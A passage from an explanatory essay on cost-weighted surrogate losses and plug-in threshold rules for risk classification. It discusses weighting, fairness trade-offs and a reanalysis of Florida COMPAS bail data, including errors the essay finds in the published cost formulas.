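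Babii and colleagues call the deep-learning rate minimax optimal, which means that no method has a faster rate in the worst case. The lower bound they compare it with comes from classification with equal costs, and it matches the rate only if the logarithmic factor is ignored. That factor, log⁶n, is larger than n up to about 20 million cases, so the bracket exceeds 1 and the formula puts no useful limit on the loss. They also prove a version with log²n for a network with one hidden layer, which is more informative at ordinary sample sizes. All these bounds contain unspecified constants and assume that training finds the exact minimum. They are evidence that the weights point the learner in the right direction, but a court can't use them to predict how large its losses will be.

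### Feeding the threshold to the network

The bound for neural networks relies on an unusual design. The planner already knows c(x), so the network doesn't have to discover it. Babii and colleagues compute it from the loss function and send it past the hidden layers directly to the last one, by what engineers call a skip connection. The hidden layers produce a number θ(x), and the last layer computes

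z = θ(x) + d₀·c(x),
output = max(z + 1, 0) − max(z − 1, 0) − 1,

where training chooses the number d₀. The output equals z when z is between −1 and 1, and otherwise stops at whichever end is nearer.

Suppose the hidden layers learn to produce 20 times the risk, and d₀ is −20. Then z is 20 times the difference between the risk and the threshold. For a defendant in group 0 with a risk of 0.6, z is 20 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 2, which the last layer lowers to 1. For a defendant in group 1 with the same risk, z is 20 × (0.6 − 0.667) = −1.33, which the last layer raises to −1. These are the ideal hinge scores, so cutting off the output does no harm here.

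The design helps most when costs differ sharply between groups or types of crime. The threshold may then jump from one defendant to the next while the risk varies smoothly, and the hidden layers have to learn only the risk. In the proof, Babii and colleagues construct such a network, which subtracts the known threshold from an estimate of the risk. A plug-in rule also compares estimated risk with the threshold, but it estimates the risk in a separate step.

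### Earlier and later results on weighted surrogates

Cost-weighted surrogates are older than the economic work. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (2010) cites a support vector machine with uneven margins from 2003 and an asymmetric form of boosting from 2007. A surrogate is valid if driving its excess loss to zero also drives the true excess loss to zero. The closest result, from Scott's *Calibrated Asymmetric Surrogate Losses* (2012), is that a surrogate is valid for equal costs exactly when its reweighted version is valid for the corresponding unequal costs, as summarised in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013).

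Scott's theorem covers one cost for false positives and one for false negatives, the same for everybody, with no loss from correct decisions. His 2011 paper, on predicting the sign of a random quantity, allows costs to differ from case to case but describes them with a single variable. Babii and colleagues allow all four losses to vary with a person's characteristics, and they add the rates for particular learners. Their general loss table matters less for the simple bail problem, because Scott's theorem can be applied to each group separately if costs are constant within each group and the classifier can use group membership. It matters more when costs also depend on the charge or the length of detention. In 2014, Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten had already put case-by-case weights into logistic regression for credit scoring, but Babii and colleagues report that those weights rested on heuristic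 arguments and differ from theirs.

A planner may also want to add a fairness goal to the error costs. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies two such goals, which require equal flagging rates across groups either for everyone or only for people who have the outcome. Its objective is the cost-weighted error minus λ times the error from using the flag to guess a person's group. Subtracting the second error favors classifiers whose flags are poor predictors of group. Both errors are discontinuous in the classifier's score, so each needs a surrogate.

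For equal flagging rates, Song and colleagues prove that two surrogates that are each valid alone give the right decisions together only if their slopes at a score of zero meet two conditions. First, the difference between the slope for positive cases and the slope for negative cases must be the same in both surrogates. Second, the slopes must satisfy an equation that relates them to the costs and to λ. The theorem assumes that the combined objective is strictly convex and has a minimum.

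The minus sign can violate this last assumption. In the fair version of logistic regression that Song and colleagues analyse, training replaces a person's risk η with η − λ(q − π), where q is the probability that someone with these characteristics belongs to a given group and π is that group's share of the population. For a person with η = 0.1, q = 0.9 and π = 0.5, setting λ to 0.5 gives an adjusted risk of −0.1. No score corresponds to a negative probability, so training can keep lowering the objective by pushing this person's score towards minus infinity. Any λ above 0.25 causes this problem for this person. Positive error costs never cause it, because they only multiply positive losses. When λ is below the limit, Song and colleagues bound the excess loss by the square root of half the surrogate excess, the same square-root relation as in the logistic bound without a margin condition.

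They tried the method on 150,000 American consumer credit records, in which 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on payments within two years. A support vector machine with equal costs missed every one of these borrowers. When a missed default had four times the cost of a needless refusal, it missed 64% of them. Changing the threshold afterwards could not easily have done this, because a support vector machine doesn't estimate probabilities. With the weights, the share of defaulters caught differed by 12.7 percentage points between borrowers under 25 and older borrowers. A fairness term with λ = 0.9 reduced this gap to 0.15 points with almost no change in the cost-weighted error. At λ = 2 the gap was 49 points, far worse than with no fairness term.

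### The simulation

Babii and colleagues tested the weights on artificial data, for which they knew the true risks. Each person has 15 randomly drawn characteristics, and 20% of people belong to the protected group, group 1. In the linear design, only group membership and three of the characteristics affect the outcome, and members of group 1 are much more likely to have it. The nonlinear design adds squares and products of the characteristics. In the 2021 paper, they report 5,000 repetitions per setting and hold back 30% of the data for testing.

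With equal costs, the choice of learner made a large difference in the nonlinear design. With samples of 1,000, logistic regression misclassified 37% of people, boosting 22%, and the neural networks 9% to 10%. The networks lost this advantage in a later run, reported in the authors' 2026 slides, where a network with one hidden layer misclassified 36% and a deep network 27%. Logistic regression and boosting changed little, at 35% and 22%. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for using neural networks on this kind of problem.

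The weights could equalise false positives between groups, but which group's weight had to rise depended on how false positives were measured. The 2021 paper counts them as a share of the whole group. By that measure, logistic regression produced more in group 0 (10%) than in group 1 (6%), and raising φ_0 to about 1.65 closed the gap but increased false negatives in group 0. However, most members of group 1 have the outcome, so few of them could be false positives. The 2026 slides divide by the number of people without the outcome, as ProPublica did. Group 1 then has the higher rate, 17% compared with 12%, and Babii and colleagues raise φ_1 instead. A planner who followed the 2021 measure would have given extra protection to group 0, which has the lower rate by the 2026 measure.

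Weighting lowered the planner's loss on average, though not in every sample. In the main comparison, φ_0 was 1.7, ψ_0 was 3, and both costs for group 1 were 1. With 1,000 people and the linear design, weighted logistic regression had a lower loss than the unweighted version in 57% of repetitions, and the unweighted loss was 5% higher on average. With 5,000 people, the figures were 76% and 6%. (In the paper's text, the two shares are 73% and 94%, which doesn't match its table.) In the nonlinear design, the weighted version had the lower loss in 93% of the smaller samples and 99% of the larger ones. When half the population belonged to group 1, it had the lower loss in only 46% of the smaller samples, although its average loss was still slightly lower.

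Unweighted logistic regression with a cutoff of one half is a weak baseline because it ignores the costs. Babii and colleagues also compared weighting with a plug-in rule, which fits the same unweighted regression and then applies the cost threshold to its probabilities. In the linear design with 1,000 people, the plug-in rule's loss was 8% higher on average, and weighting had the lower loss in 67% of repetitions. With 5,000 people, the difference fell to 1% and the share to 55%. In the nonlinear design, the average losses were practically the same at both sample sizes.

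## Should the preferences enter the training or the decision threshold?

In the simulation by Babii and colleagues, a plug-in rule came close to weighted training once there was enough data. Rambachan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer the plug-in rule. They argue that a planner who makes the decisions directly should train the most accurate predictor possible, with group membership as an input, and express any concern for equity only in the thresholds. They call this result equity irrelevance because the planner's equity preferences don't affect how the predictor is trained.

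### The case for leaving the predictor alone

Their setting is the programme with a limited number of places, in which the planner gives group g a welfare weight v_g. The planner doesn't know the expected outcome θ(g, w) for people in group g with other characteristics w. The planner therefore starts with prior beliefs about it and updates them with the training data D by Bayes' rule. The expected welfare from an admission rule t is then

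Σ v_g E[θ(g, w) | D] t(g, w) P(g, w).

The data affect this sum only through the expected value E[θ(g, w) | D], and the welfare weights only multiply that value. Two planners with the same beliefs and different weights therefore make the same predictions and differ only in whom they admit. This is the core of Proposition 1, in which the best rule admits people whose expected outcome is above a threshold for their group.

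The planner should ignore the training data in only one case, when learning about the recorded outcome reveals nothing about the outcome of interest under the planner's prior beliefs (Proposition 2). An employer who cares about productivity but has only performance reviews should use them if they contain any information about productivity, even if they are biased against one group.

Proposition 3 shows that this idealised planner can use ordinary software, provided its predictions of the recorded outcome converge to the true probabilities for every combination of characteristics as the data grow. The planner combines those predictions with prior beliefs about how the recorded outcome relates to the outcome of interest. With enough data, the resulting beliefs are practically the same as those from a full Bayesian calculation.

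Rambachan and colleagues' intuition is that no planner wants to destroy useful information. Suppose a two-year gap in a résumé predicts low productivity among men but not among women. A predictor without data on applicants' sex has to give both the same score, which is too low for the women and too high for the men. A planner who wants to hire more women gains nothing from that mistake.

The same reasoning applies to the error costs φ_g and ψ_g. When the risk η is uncertain, the expected losses from detention and release depend on the data only through the expected risk E[η | D]. The planner compares this expected risk with the usual threshold c_g.

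Both propositions rest on assumptions that a real court may not meet. Proposition 1 holds for any amount of data, but it requires a planner who has prior beliefs about every possible pattern of risks and updates them exactly. Proposition 3 replaces that planner with a standard learner, but it requires accurate predictions for every combination of characteristics. In the model each characteristic is a yes-or-no fact, so 30 characteristics and two groups produce more than two billion combinations. A court with records on a few thousand defendants has seen almost none of them, so its predictions for the rest depend on an assumed form for the risk, which may be wrong.

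The model also assumes the planner can use any admission rule, but the argument doesn't need this assumption. Suppose a court wants a rule simple enough to print on a card. It can estimate the risks with the most accurate model available, then search the simple rules for the one with the lowest expected cost. The costs affect the search but not the risk estimates. The argument fails when the predictor itself has to be simple, because one formula then has to serve as both the prediction and the decision rule.

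### When both methods give the same decisions

The ideal score from weighted training is positive exactly when the risk exceeds c(x). A learner flexible enough to reach that score therefore makes the same decisions as a plug-in rule with the correct risks.

Suppose defendants fall into three equally large bins, ordered by number of prior arrests, with true risks of 10%, 20% and 90%. If φ is 0.3 and ψ is 0.7 for everyone, the threshold is 0.3, and the court should detain only the defendants in the third bin. The table shows the probabilities that different models produce in very large samples, and each model's cutoff.

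| | First bin | Second bin | Third bin | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Flexible model, weighted | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Straight-line logistic, unweighted | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Straight-line logistic, weighted | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

A flexible model gives each bin its own probability. When trained without weights, it outputs the true risks, and the plug-in rule compares them with 0.3. Training with weights raises the outputs, and the threshold is then 0.5. Both versions flag only the third bin.

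An ordinary logistic regression can also give the same decisions whether the costs enter the training or the threshold, if it describes the risk correctly, the costs are constant within each group, and the model has a separate intercept for each group. Weighting can go wrong when costs vary from person to person, even if the risk model is right. The ideal weighted score is the log odds of reoffending plus log[ψ(x)/φ(x)]. If a needless detention has a cost of 1 per month in jail, the second term includes −log(months). A regression that includes the number of months but not its logarithm cannot reproduce this score. The plug-in rule avoids the problem because it calculates the threshold separately.

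### When the model is wrong

The last two rows of the table come from a logistic regression whose log odds must rise by the same amount from each bin to the next. The true risk barely rises between the first two bins and then jumps. The fitted curve can't match this pattern, so it puts the second bin too high, at 0.32, and the plug-in rule wrongly detains the people in it. Weighted training leads to the same error because it puts the second bin at 0.53, above the 0.5 cutoff for that method.

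With 100 defendants in each bin, detaining only the third bin has an expected loss of 24, and detaining the second bin as well raises this to 34. The simple model could have avoided the extra loss, since any line that crosses the cutoff between the second and third bins gives the right decisions. A method that minimises this expected loss directly would produce such a line. The logistic loss, with or without weights, also falls when the model fits more closely in bins where the decision is already clear.

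Elliott and Lieli make the general point that a model can decide correctly even when its probabilities are badly wrong, as long as each person's falls on the right side of the threshold. For example, if a risk curve crosses the threshold three times, a cubic formula can reproduce the best decisions even if the curve is not cubic. Their estimator therefore chooses the rule with the highest total utility on past cases, which amounts to minimising the cost of errors directly.

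The test used two artificial populations. In the first, with 75 training cases, the true model is a cubic logit. In the second, with 500 training cases, no logit with a finite number of polynomial terms is correct. The table gives the utility each method achieved on new cases, as a percentage of what someone who knew the true probabilities would achieve. The kernel method estimates the probabilities without assuming a formula for them.

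| | Logit, linear | Logit, cubic | Kernel | Direct, linear | Direct, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population, threshold 0.5 | 37 | 73 | 49 | 50 | 67 |
| First population, threshold varies | 12 | 67 | 35 | 32 | 61 |
| Second population, equal stakes | 60 | 60 | 75 | 71 | 81 |
| Second population, higher stakes in the middle | 30 | 34 | 59 | 57 | 72 |

The logit performs better than the direct method when its form is correct, because it uses the data more efficiently, but it performs worse when its form is wrong, sometimes by a wide margin. An analyst may not notice that the form is wrong, because a standard test rejected the linear model for the first population only about a third of the time. Accuracy can also fail to show the loss in utility. With the varying threshold, the linear logit classified 53% of new cases correctly and the linear direct method 54%, but the direct method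 achieved almost three times as much utility.

In the abstract of their 2013 version, Elliott and Lieli claim large gains when models are misspecified. The simulations support this for populations designed to cross the threshold several times, but also show that a better predictor can recover much of the loss. In the second population with equal stakes, replacing the logit with the kernel estimate raised the plug-in rule from 60% to 75%, compared with 81% for the best direct method. Lenders face the same choice because they often apply a fixed cutoff to a fitted model of default, as Lieli and White point out in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*.

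Direct minimisation can overfit by fitting chance patterns in the training sample. For the first population with a threshold of 0.5, the cubic direct rule achieved 226% of the available utility on its training data but only 67% on new cases. The cubic logit fell less, from 139% to 73%. A later paper, *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction* (2021), adds a penalty for complexity to reduce this overfitting.

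These results don't automatically apply to the weighted surrogates of Babii and colleagues. In the three-bin example, the direct method succeeds but the surrogate fails.

### Can a better surrogate solve the problem?

The usual guarantees for surrogate losses assume that the permitted classifiers include the best possible one. That assumption can fail when a policy, for reasons unrelated to how risk is distributed, limits which sets of people a classifier can flag, for example by requiring equal flagging rates in two groups. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, study whether training with a surrogate loss still finds the best permitted classifier in such cases.

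Suppose both errors have a cost of 1, and a policy requires the same decision for 25 defendants with a risk of 90% and 75 with a risk of 30%. Releasing everyone leads to 45 errors on average and detaining everyone leads to 55, so the court should release them. Under the policy, the two groups' scores can differ in size but must have the same sign. The lowest total logistic loss is 86.7 with positive scores, which mean detention, and 91.1 with negative scores, so training picks detention. This happens because a confident positive score for the 25 high-risk defendants reduces the logistic loss a lot, while a score just above zero for the other 75 adds little. With the hinge loss, the corresponding totals are 80 and 70, so training picks release.

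In this small example, the analyst could merge the two kinds of people and estimate a single risk of 45%. But under a requirement such as equal flagging rates, the analyst has no obvious way to merge people.

Kitagawa and colleagues prove that only the hinge loss, among the standard surrogates and up to rescaling, always ranks permitted sets of flagged people in the same order as the true error count. They extend the result to cost weights by showing that a weighted problem is equivalent to an unweighted one in a population with adjusted risks. This is a stronger reason to choose the hinge than the faster rate Babii and colleagues found for it, because it concerns whether training is directed at the right rule.

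But under the theorem, the score can take any size for each person, as long as the flagged set is permitted. If the formula also limits the score, the result can fail. In the three-bin example, a straight line trained with the weighted hinge loss gives scores of −1, 0 and 1. The second bin's score equals the cutoff, so its decision depends on how the software treats a zero.

Kitagawa and colleagues give two conditions that together prevent this failure. First, applying any cutoff to any available score, not only a cutoff of zero, must flag a permitted set of people. Second, for every permitted set, the available scores must include one that is 1 inside the set and −1 outside it. Straight lines fail the second condition because they can't jump from −1 to 1. Scores that never fall as a characteristic rises meet both conditions, and the analyst can find the best one by linear programming, a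 fast standard technique.

Even then, training has to reach the exact minimum. Suppose two kinds of people are equally common, and the first always has the outcome while the second never does. If the second kind's score must be at least as high as the first's, the best permitted rule gets half the decisions right. A rule that scores the first kind −0.01 and the second 0.01 gets every decision wrong, even though its hinge loss is within 0.01 of the minimum.

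A court that requires a short scoring formula is therefore safer if it first estimates the risks flexibly and then searches the permitted formulas, although the search can be slow.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

Training weights matter when the learner can't fit every case, because they affect which errors remain. A network with more parameters than training cases can often fit all of them, leaving no training errors to trade off.

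Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weights on several network designs, tasks and data sets, with ratios between the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it faded, and after enough training most ratios gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. The error costs in the bail examples, such as 2 to 1, are much milder than 256 to 1, so a planner could specify them correctly in the software and still get the same classifier as without them.

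The logistic loss helps explain this fading. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its scores larger, whatever the weights are. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops the theory, relating the fading to the margin (how far the training cases are from the decision boundary) and to the implicit bias of gradient descent (the tendency of this usual step-by-step training method to favour some perfect fits over others).

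The guarantee that Babii and colleagues prove for deep networks doesn't rule out this problem in practice. It assumes a limit on how fast the network grows with the data, and large modern networks often have far more parameters than training cases.

Stopping the training early can preserve the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the network's parameters, restores only part of the effect. It also makes the influence of the planner's costs depend on the strength of the penalty, a technical setting unrelated to policy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, also partly helps. The survey describes methods that learn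 the weights during training to make networks more robust, but a planner who has decided how bad each error is doesn't want the software to choose new weights.

A plug-in rule can also fail. A network that has memorised its training data tends to produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3 changes few decisions. The fix is simpler, however. The analyst can compare the predicted probabilities with outcomes in cases held back from training, correct the probabilities, and then apply the cost threshold.

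### How limited data shift the trade-off between groups

Even a correct method with the right weights can miss the balance between groups that the planner intended. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study a planner who must use one linear formula for two groups and wants to minimise a weighted average of their squared prediction errors. The weight on each group matters because a single formula can't fit both groups perfectly.

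With one characteristic, let β_r and β_b be the coefficients that would suit each group best, and let s_r and s_b be the average squared value of the characteristic in each group. The best shared coefficient is

β = (v_r s_r β_r + v_b s_b β_b) / (v_r s_r + v_b s_b).

Under equal welfare weights, the best shared β is closer to the coefficient of the group with the larger s, because the same error in β causes larger prediction errors in that group. If s_b is four times s_r, β is four fifths of the way towards the blue group's coefficient.

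Now suppose that s_r and s_b are both 1, the welfare weights are both 1/2, β_r is 0 and β_b is 1. The best shared coefficient is 0.5, which gives each group an avoidable error of 0.25. If limited data lead to an estimate of 0.6 instead, the red group's error rises by 0.11 to 0.36 and the blue group's falls by 0.09 to 0.16. The planner's loss, which is the average of the two errors, rises by only 0.01 to 0.26.

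Fallah and colleagues show that this pattern is general. Near the planner's optimum, a small estimation error has a first-order effect on each group, but these effects cancel in the weighted average. They prove for a simple class of populations that, in large samples, each group has a nearly even chance of doing better under the estimated formula than under the ideal one. The two groups can't both do better, since the ideal formula minimises the weighted average.

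Part of the shift is systematic, because the estimated formula is biased when the planner also has to estimate how the characteristics are distributed. The bias grows with the difference between β_r and β_b. In simulations, Fallah and colleagues also calculated an effective weight, which is the weight whose ideal trade-off is closest to the one the estimated formula achieved. A group's effective weight was larger than the weight the planner chose when the chosen weight was very small, and smaller when it was very large.

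Estimation error can harm one group more than another even when the planner collects equal amounts of data from each. In a simulation with 30 people per group and 15 characteristics, it did more harm to the group with more widely spread characteristics. If the planner already knows how the characteristics are distributed in each group, the best sample is larger for the group with the larger welfare weight, noisier outcomes or more widely spread characteristics. If the planner doesn't know the distributions and the groups differ greatly, more equal samples are better, even when the welfare weights are unequal.

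The main results concern squared prediction errors in linear models, not the costs of detention decisions. Fallah and colleagues find the same mechanisms in logistic regression, using a large-sample approximation. The transfer between groups depends on the shared formula. If each group has its own predictor, as equity irrelevance permits, an error in one group's coefficients doesn't affect the other group, but each predictor has less data to learn from.

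### Which method to use in practice

Costs are easier to change under a plug-in rule. If a new court administration raises φ_1, only the threshold for group 1 changes, and the model doesn't need to be refitted. Weighted training requires refitting the model, and when both groups share coefficients, this can change decisions about group 0 even though that group's costs haven't changed.

A plug-in rule also doesn't distort the probabilities as weighting does, so a second agency with different error costs can apply its own threshold to them.

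Babii and colleagues value their weights for making the policy choice visible, but the plug-in rule makes it easier to see in an individual case. A court can tell a defendant that the estimated risk was 60% and the threshold was 67%. Weighted training mixes the costs into the coefficients, so even someone who knows φ_g and ψ_g can't easily tell how they affected one person's score. The plug-in rule is also easier to audit, because an auditor can check separately whether the predictions are accurate and whether the thresholds reflect the stated policy.

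Weighting has a clearer advantage with learners such as support vector machines, which don't estimate probabilities. It may also help when a simple model is wrong, but the three-bin example shows that it can repeat the plug-in rule's mistake. For most courts and agencies, the better starting point is a flexible risk model with a cost threshold. An analyst can also train a weighted classifier and compare the planner's loss from both on held-out cases. Checking the risk model matters most near the threshold. If the threshold is 67%, estimating a defendant's risk at 5% when it is really 15% doesn't change the decision, but estimating it at 70% when it is really 60% leads to a detention that is needless under the planner's own costs.

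## What happened when the method was tried on Florida bail data?

Babii and colleagues have applied their weights twice to the records that ProPublica collected in Broward County. In the 2020 and 2021 versions of the paper, they took the costs from a published study of pretrial detention and tested whether weighting lowers the total cost. In the 2026 slides, they dropped those costs and varied only the false-positive cost for Black defendants to see how the error rates change. The samples and variables differ, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

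### The records

ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for all 18,610 people scored in the county in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom officials had scored before trial. The reporters looked up each person's later criminal record by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases by hand, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted reoffending within two years, the benchmark that ProPublica says the makers of COMPAS had used.

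A two-year reoffending window is a poor fit for a bail decision because detention before trial prevents offences only until the trial. Someone who gets a new charge after 20 months counts as a missed reoffender, although detention probably wouldn't have prevented the offence. The outcome also leaves out whether a defendant will come back to court, which judges have to consider.

ProPublica made the processing error that Barenstein found when it cut the file down to people with two years of follow-up. Among people scored too late for that, it dropped only those who had not reoffended. Suppose the county scored 100 people a year before the records ended, and 20 of them reoffended in that year. The file would include those 20 but not the other 80, making both the reoffending rate and the share of flagged people who reoffend too high. The false-negative rate would hardly change, because it is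 calculated only from reoffenders, and the extra 20 are about as likely as the others to have a high score. The error doesn't affect the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend.

The 2021 application uses 11,181 records, including 5,751 for Black defendants and 3,822 for white defendants. Babii and colleagues write that they kept only people with two years of follow-up and counted only violent reoffending, but their numbers don't match either description. The sample is almost as large as ProPublica's whole pretrial file, while the version with two years of follow-up has little more than 7,000 people. And 3,695 people, or 33%, count as reoffenders, which is far too many for violent crime alone, because ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS expected to commit a violent crime went on to do so. The outcome is probably any new offence, over periods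 of different lengths. If that's right, some of the people recorded as law-abiding hadn't been followed for long enough.

### Weighting by the costs of detention

This application uses a small model whose inputs are race, sex, the number of prior offences, whether the charge is a felony, the COMPAS score, and an interaction that lets the score count differently by race. The score is an input, so the classifier builds on COMPAS rather than replacing it. Babii and colleagues say they set out only to compare weighted with unweighted training, not their method with COMPAS or with judges.

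The costs come from Baughman's *Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2017), and Babii and colleagues double most of them for Black defendants. For logistic regression, Babii and colleagues report these results:

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 6,680 | 5,909 |
| False positives | 105 | 143 |
| False negatives | 577 | 549 |
| AUC on test cases | 0.69 | 0.67 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend, so random guessing gives 0.5. Weighting made the ranking slightly worse but lowered the total cost by 12%. Both can happen because AUC doesn't depend on the costs or the cutoff.

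More complex learners lowered the cost further. The best weighted neural network, with two hidden layers and the hinge loss, reached 5,442, which is 8% below weighted logistic regression. Weighted boosting did slightly better, at 5,433, although the text of the 2020 version describes boosting as worse than logistic regression. The hinge loss has stronger theoretical support than the logistic loss, but the choice between them made little practical difference on these data. Without hidden layers, the hinge loss gave slightly lower costs when the training was weighted and slightly higher costs when it wasn't.

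As in the simulation, the unweighted model is a weak baseline. A plug-in rule with the same inputs would show how much of the saving comes from weighted training and how much from simply taking costs into account.

### Two costs in the wrong places

The total cost itself has a more serious problem. Write D for the cost of the time in jail, C for the cost of a new crime, and B for the benefit of detaining someone who would have reoffended. The preference factor γ is 2 for Black defendants and 1 for everyone else. The printed formulas assign these losses:

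| Decision and outcome | Loss |
|---|---|
| Detain, would have reoffended | D − γB |
| Detain, would not have reoffended | γC |
| Release, reoffends | γD |
| Release, doesn't reoffend | 0 |

The formulas in the second and third rows are reversed. They assign a needless detention the cost of a new crime, and a missed reoffender the cost of a jail stay that never happened. This contradicts Babii and colleagues' own definition of C as the cost of recidivism after a false negative. Their introduction swaps the labels of the two errors, and the formulas would be right under those labels, so this might have been only a slip in notation.

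The results suggest that each false positive was instead assigned the cost of recidivism. The unweighted model's 105 false positives have a total cost of 2,415, or exactly 23 each, and 23 is the cost of recidivism in the paper's supplement. A cost based on jail time would vary with the length of the stay. The table is also unlikely to have swapped the counts of false positives and false negatives. When a third of defendants reoffend and the cutoff is one half, an unweighted model with modest accuracy flags few people and misses many reoffenders, which fits 105 false positives and 577 false negatives.

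The swap changes which decisions are best. Under the printed formulas, when γ is 1, a needless detention adds a loss of C, and releasing a reoffender adds D − (D − B) = B. The threshold is therefore C/(C + B), which does not depend on D, the cost of jail. With the two costs swapped back, the threshold is D/(C + B), which rises with the cost of jail, as it should. If C is 23 and we suppose B is 30 and D is 10, the printed formulas give a threshold of 43% and the corrected ones 19%.

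For Black defendants, the printed formulas give 2C/(2C + 2B + D). A longer stay in jail then lowers the threshold, so the people who would lose the most from detention are the easiest to detain. The doubling itself has little effect on the threshold, because it multiplies nearly all of the group's losses and so largely cancels. With the same numbers, it shifts the threshold slightly towards detention, from 43% to 40% under the printed formulas and from 19% to 17% under the corrected ones.

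The reported totals don't reflect the doubling either. Half the sample is Black, so some of the 105 false positives must be too, and each of those would cost 46 at the doubled rate. But the total of 2,415 is exactly 23 per false positive, so it doesn't include the preference factors, whatever role they had in training.

The error counts are still somewhat useful, because counting errors doesn't require deciding how bad each kind is. The weighted model makes 38 more needless detentions and misses 28 fewer reoffenders. On balance it detains 66 more people, of whom 28, or 42%, would have reoffended. Detaining them is worthwhile only if the right threshold is below 42%. A court that considered a false negative 2.6 times as bad as a false positive, the lowest estimate Chouldechova cited, would have a threshold of 28% and would prefer the weighted model. If it considered the two errors equally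 bad, its threshold would be 50% and it would prefer the other model.

### Did weighting reduce racial bias?

The Kenan Institute at the University of North Carolina, where Ghysels teaches, published a summary of the research titled *Fairness in Machine Learning*. The summary claims more than the paper does. It reports a cost reduction of 10% to 13%, with slightly more false positives and fewer false negatives, and adds that the model "lowers racial bias in pretrial detention."

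The published results don't support that last claim. Neither the main table nor the corresponding table in the supplement gives error rates by race, so readers can't tell whether the gap that ProPublica found shrank or grew. The gap in false-positive rates may well have grown, because weighting increased needless detentions overall and what remains of the doubling lowers the threshold for Black defendants relative to otherwise identical white defendants.

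### Raising one group's false-positive cost

The 2026 slides address the racial gap directly. Their sample has 8,227 defendants, half of them Black, 34% white and 16% from other groups, and again 33% reoffended. The data include 789 variables rather than a handful, and most record past and current charges in detail. Babii and colleagues first fit a LASSO without cost weights. Its AUC on test cases peaks when it uses 152 variables. Past assaults and current or past thefts raise the predicted odds of reoffending, while age and being female lower them. Being African American also raises them, so the model assigns a Black defendant a higher risk than a non-Black defendant with the same record.

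They then vary the false-negative cost for everyone from 0 to 10, with the false-positive cost at 1. A false-negative cost of 2 puts the threshold at 33%, which is the average risk in this sample. A cost of 10 lowers it to 9%, so a court would detain nearly everybody unless the model identified many very low-risk people.

The main experiment varies φ_1, the false-positive cost for Black defendants, from 0.5 to 2.5. If the other costs are 1, the threshold for Black defendants rises from 33% to 71% over this range. Babii and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weights can equalise error rates between racial groups. They plot the rates for LASSO and boosting but don't state the weight at which the false-positive rates are equal. The value of 1.65 in the 2021 paper comes from simulated data and doesn't apply to Florida.

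To see how the rates have to move, suppose Black defendants' risks of reoffending are spread evenly between 0 and 75%, everyone else's are spread evenly between 0 and 60%, and the court knows each person's risk. These ranges are invented, but with two groups of equal size they give an overall reoffending rate of 34%, close to the rate in the slides. Negative predictive value, which the slides also plot, is the share of unflagged people who don't reoffend.

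| | Threshold | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, φ_1 = 0.5 | 33% | 41% | 20% | 54% | 83% |
| Black defendants, φ_1 = 1 | 50% | 20% | 44% | 63% | 75% |
| Black defendants, φ_1 = 1.5 | 60% | 10% | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| Black defendants, φ_1 = 2 | 67% | 5% | 79% | 71% | 67% |
| Black defendants, φ_1 = 2.5 | 71% | 2% | 91% | 73% | 64% |
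| Everyone else, φ_0 = 1 | 50% | 11% | 69% | 55% | 75% |

With equal error costs, Black defendants who wouldn't reoffend are almost twice as likely to be detained as other defendants who wouldn't. The false-positive rates become equal when φ_1 is just under 1.5. At that point, the false-negative rate for Black defendants has risen from 44% to 63%, and the gap in positive predictive value has widened from about 8 percentage points to 12.

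A planner who wanted equal predictive values would have to move φ_1 the other way, to about 0.54, which would raise the false-positive rate for Black defendants to 38%. The slides list both criteria as goals that the weights can achieve, but in this example, adjusting only φ_1 to get closer to one means moving away from the other.

The cost ratio also determines how many reoffenders the court releases for each needless detention it avoids. The people whose decisions change after a small increase in φ_1 all have a risk near the threshold. Out of these, a share c_1 would reoffend and a share 1 − c_1 would not, and c_1/(1 − c_1) equals φ_1/ψ_1. When φ_1 is 2 and ψ_1 is 1, the court therefore releases two people who will reoffend for each further person it spares from needless detention. If p is the group's base rate, then for small changes

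rise in false-negative rate = (φ_1/ψ_1) × [(1 − p)/p] × fall in false-positive rate.

In the example, p is 37.5%. Lowering the false-positive rate by one percentage point raises the false-negative rate by 1.7 points at equal costs and by 3.3 points at φ_1 = 2. Each further one-point cut means releasing more reoffenders than the one before.

### Who bears the added errors

By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who didn't reoffend. To lower their false-positive rate to the 23% rate for white defendants, a court would have to stop flagging 384 of those 805. It can't tell in advance who won't reoffend, so it would also have to release people with similar scores who will. If half the people it newly releases are reoffenders, it would release 384 reoffenders as well.

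The false-negative rate for Black defendants would then rise from 28% to 48%, which happens to match the rate for white defendants. Both of ProPublica's complaints would disappear. But 70% of flagged Black defendants would be reoffenders, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants, so the gap on equivant's preferred measure would grow from 4 points to 11. These figures are rough because the counts contain the error that Barenstein found and the one-half is an assumption.

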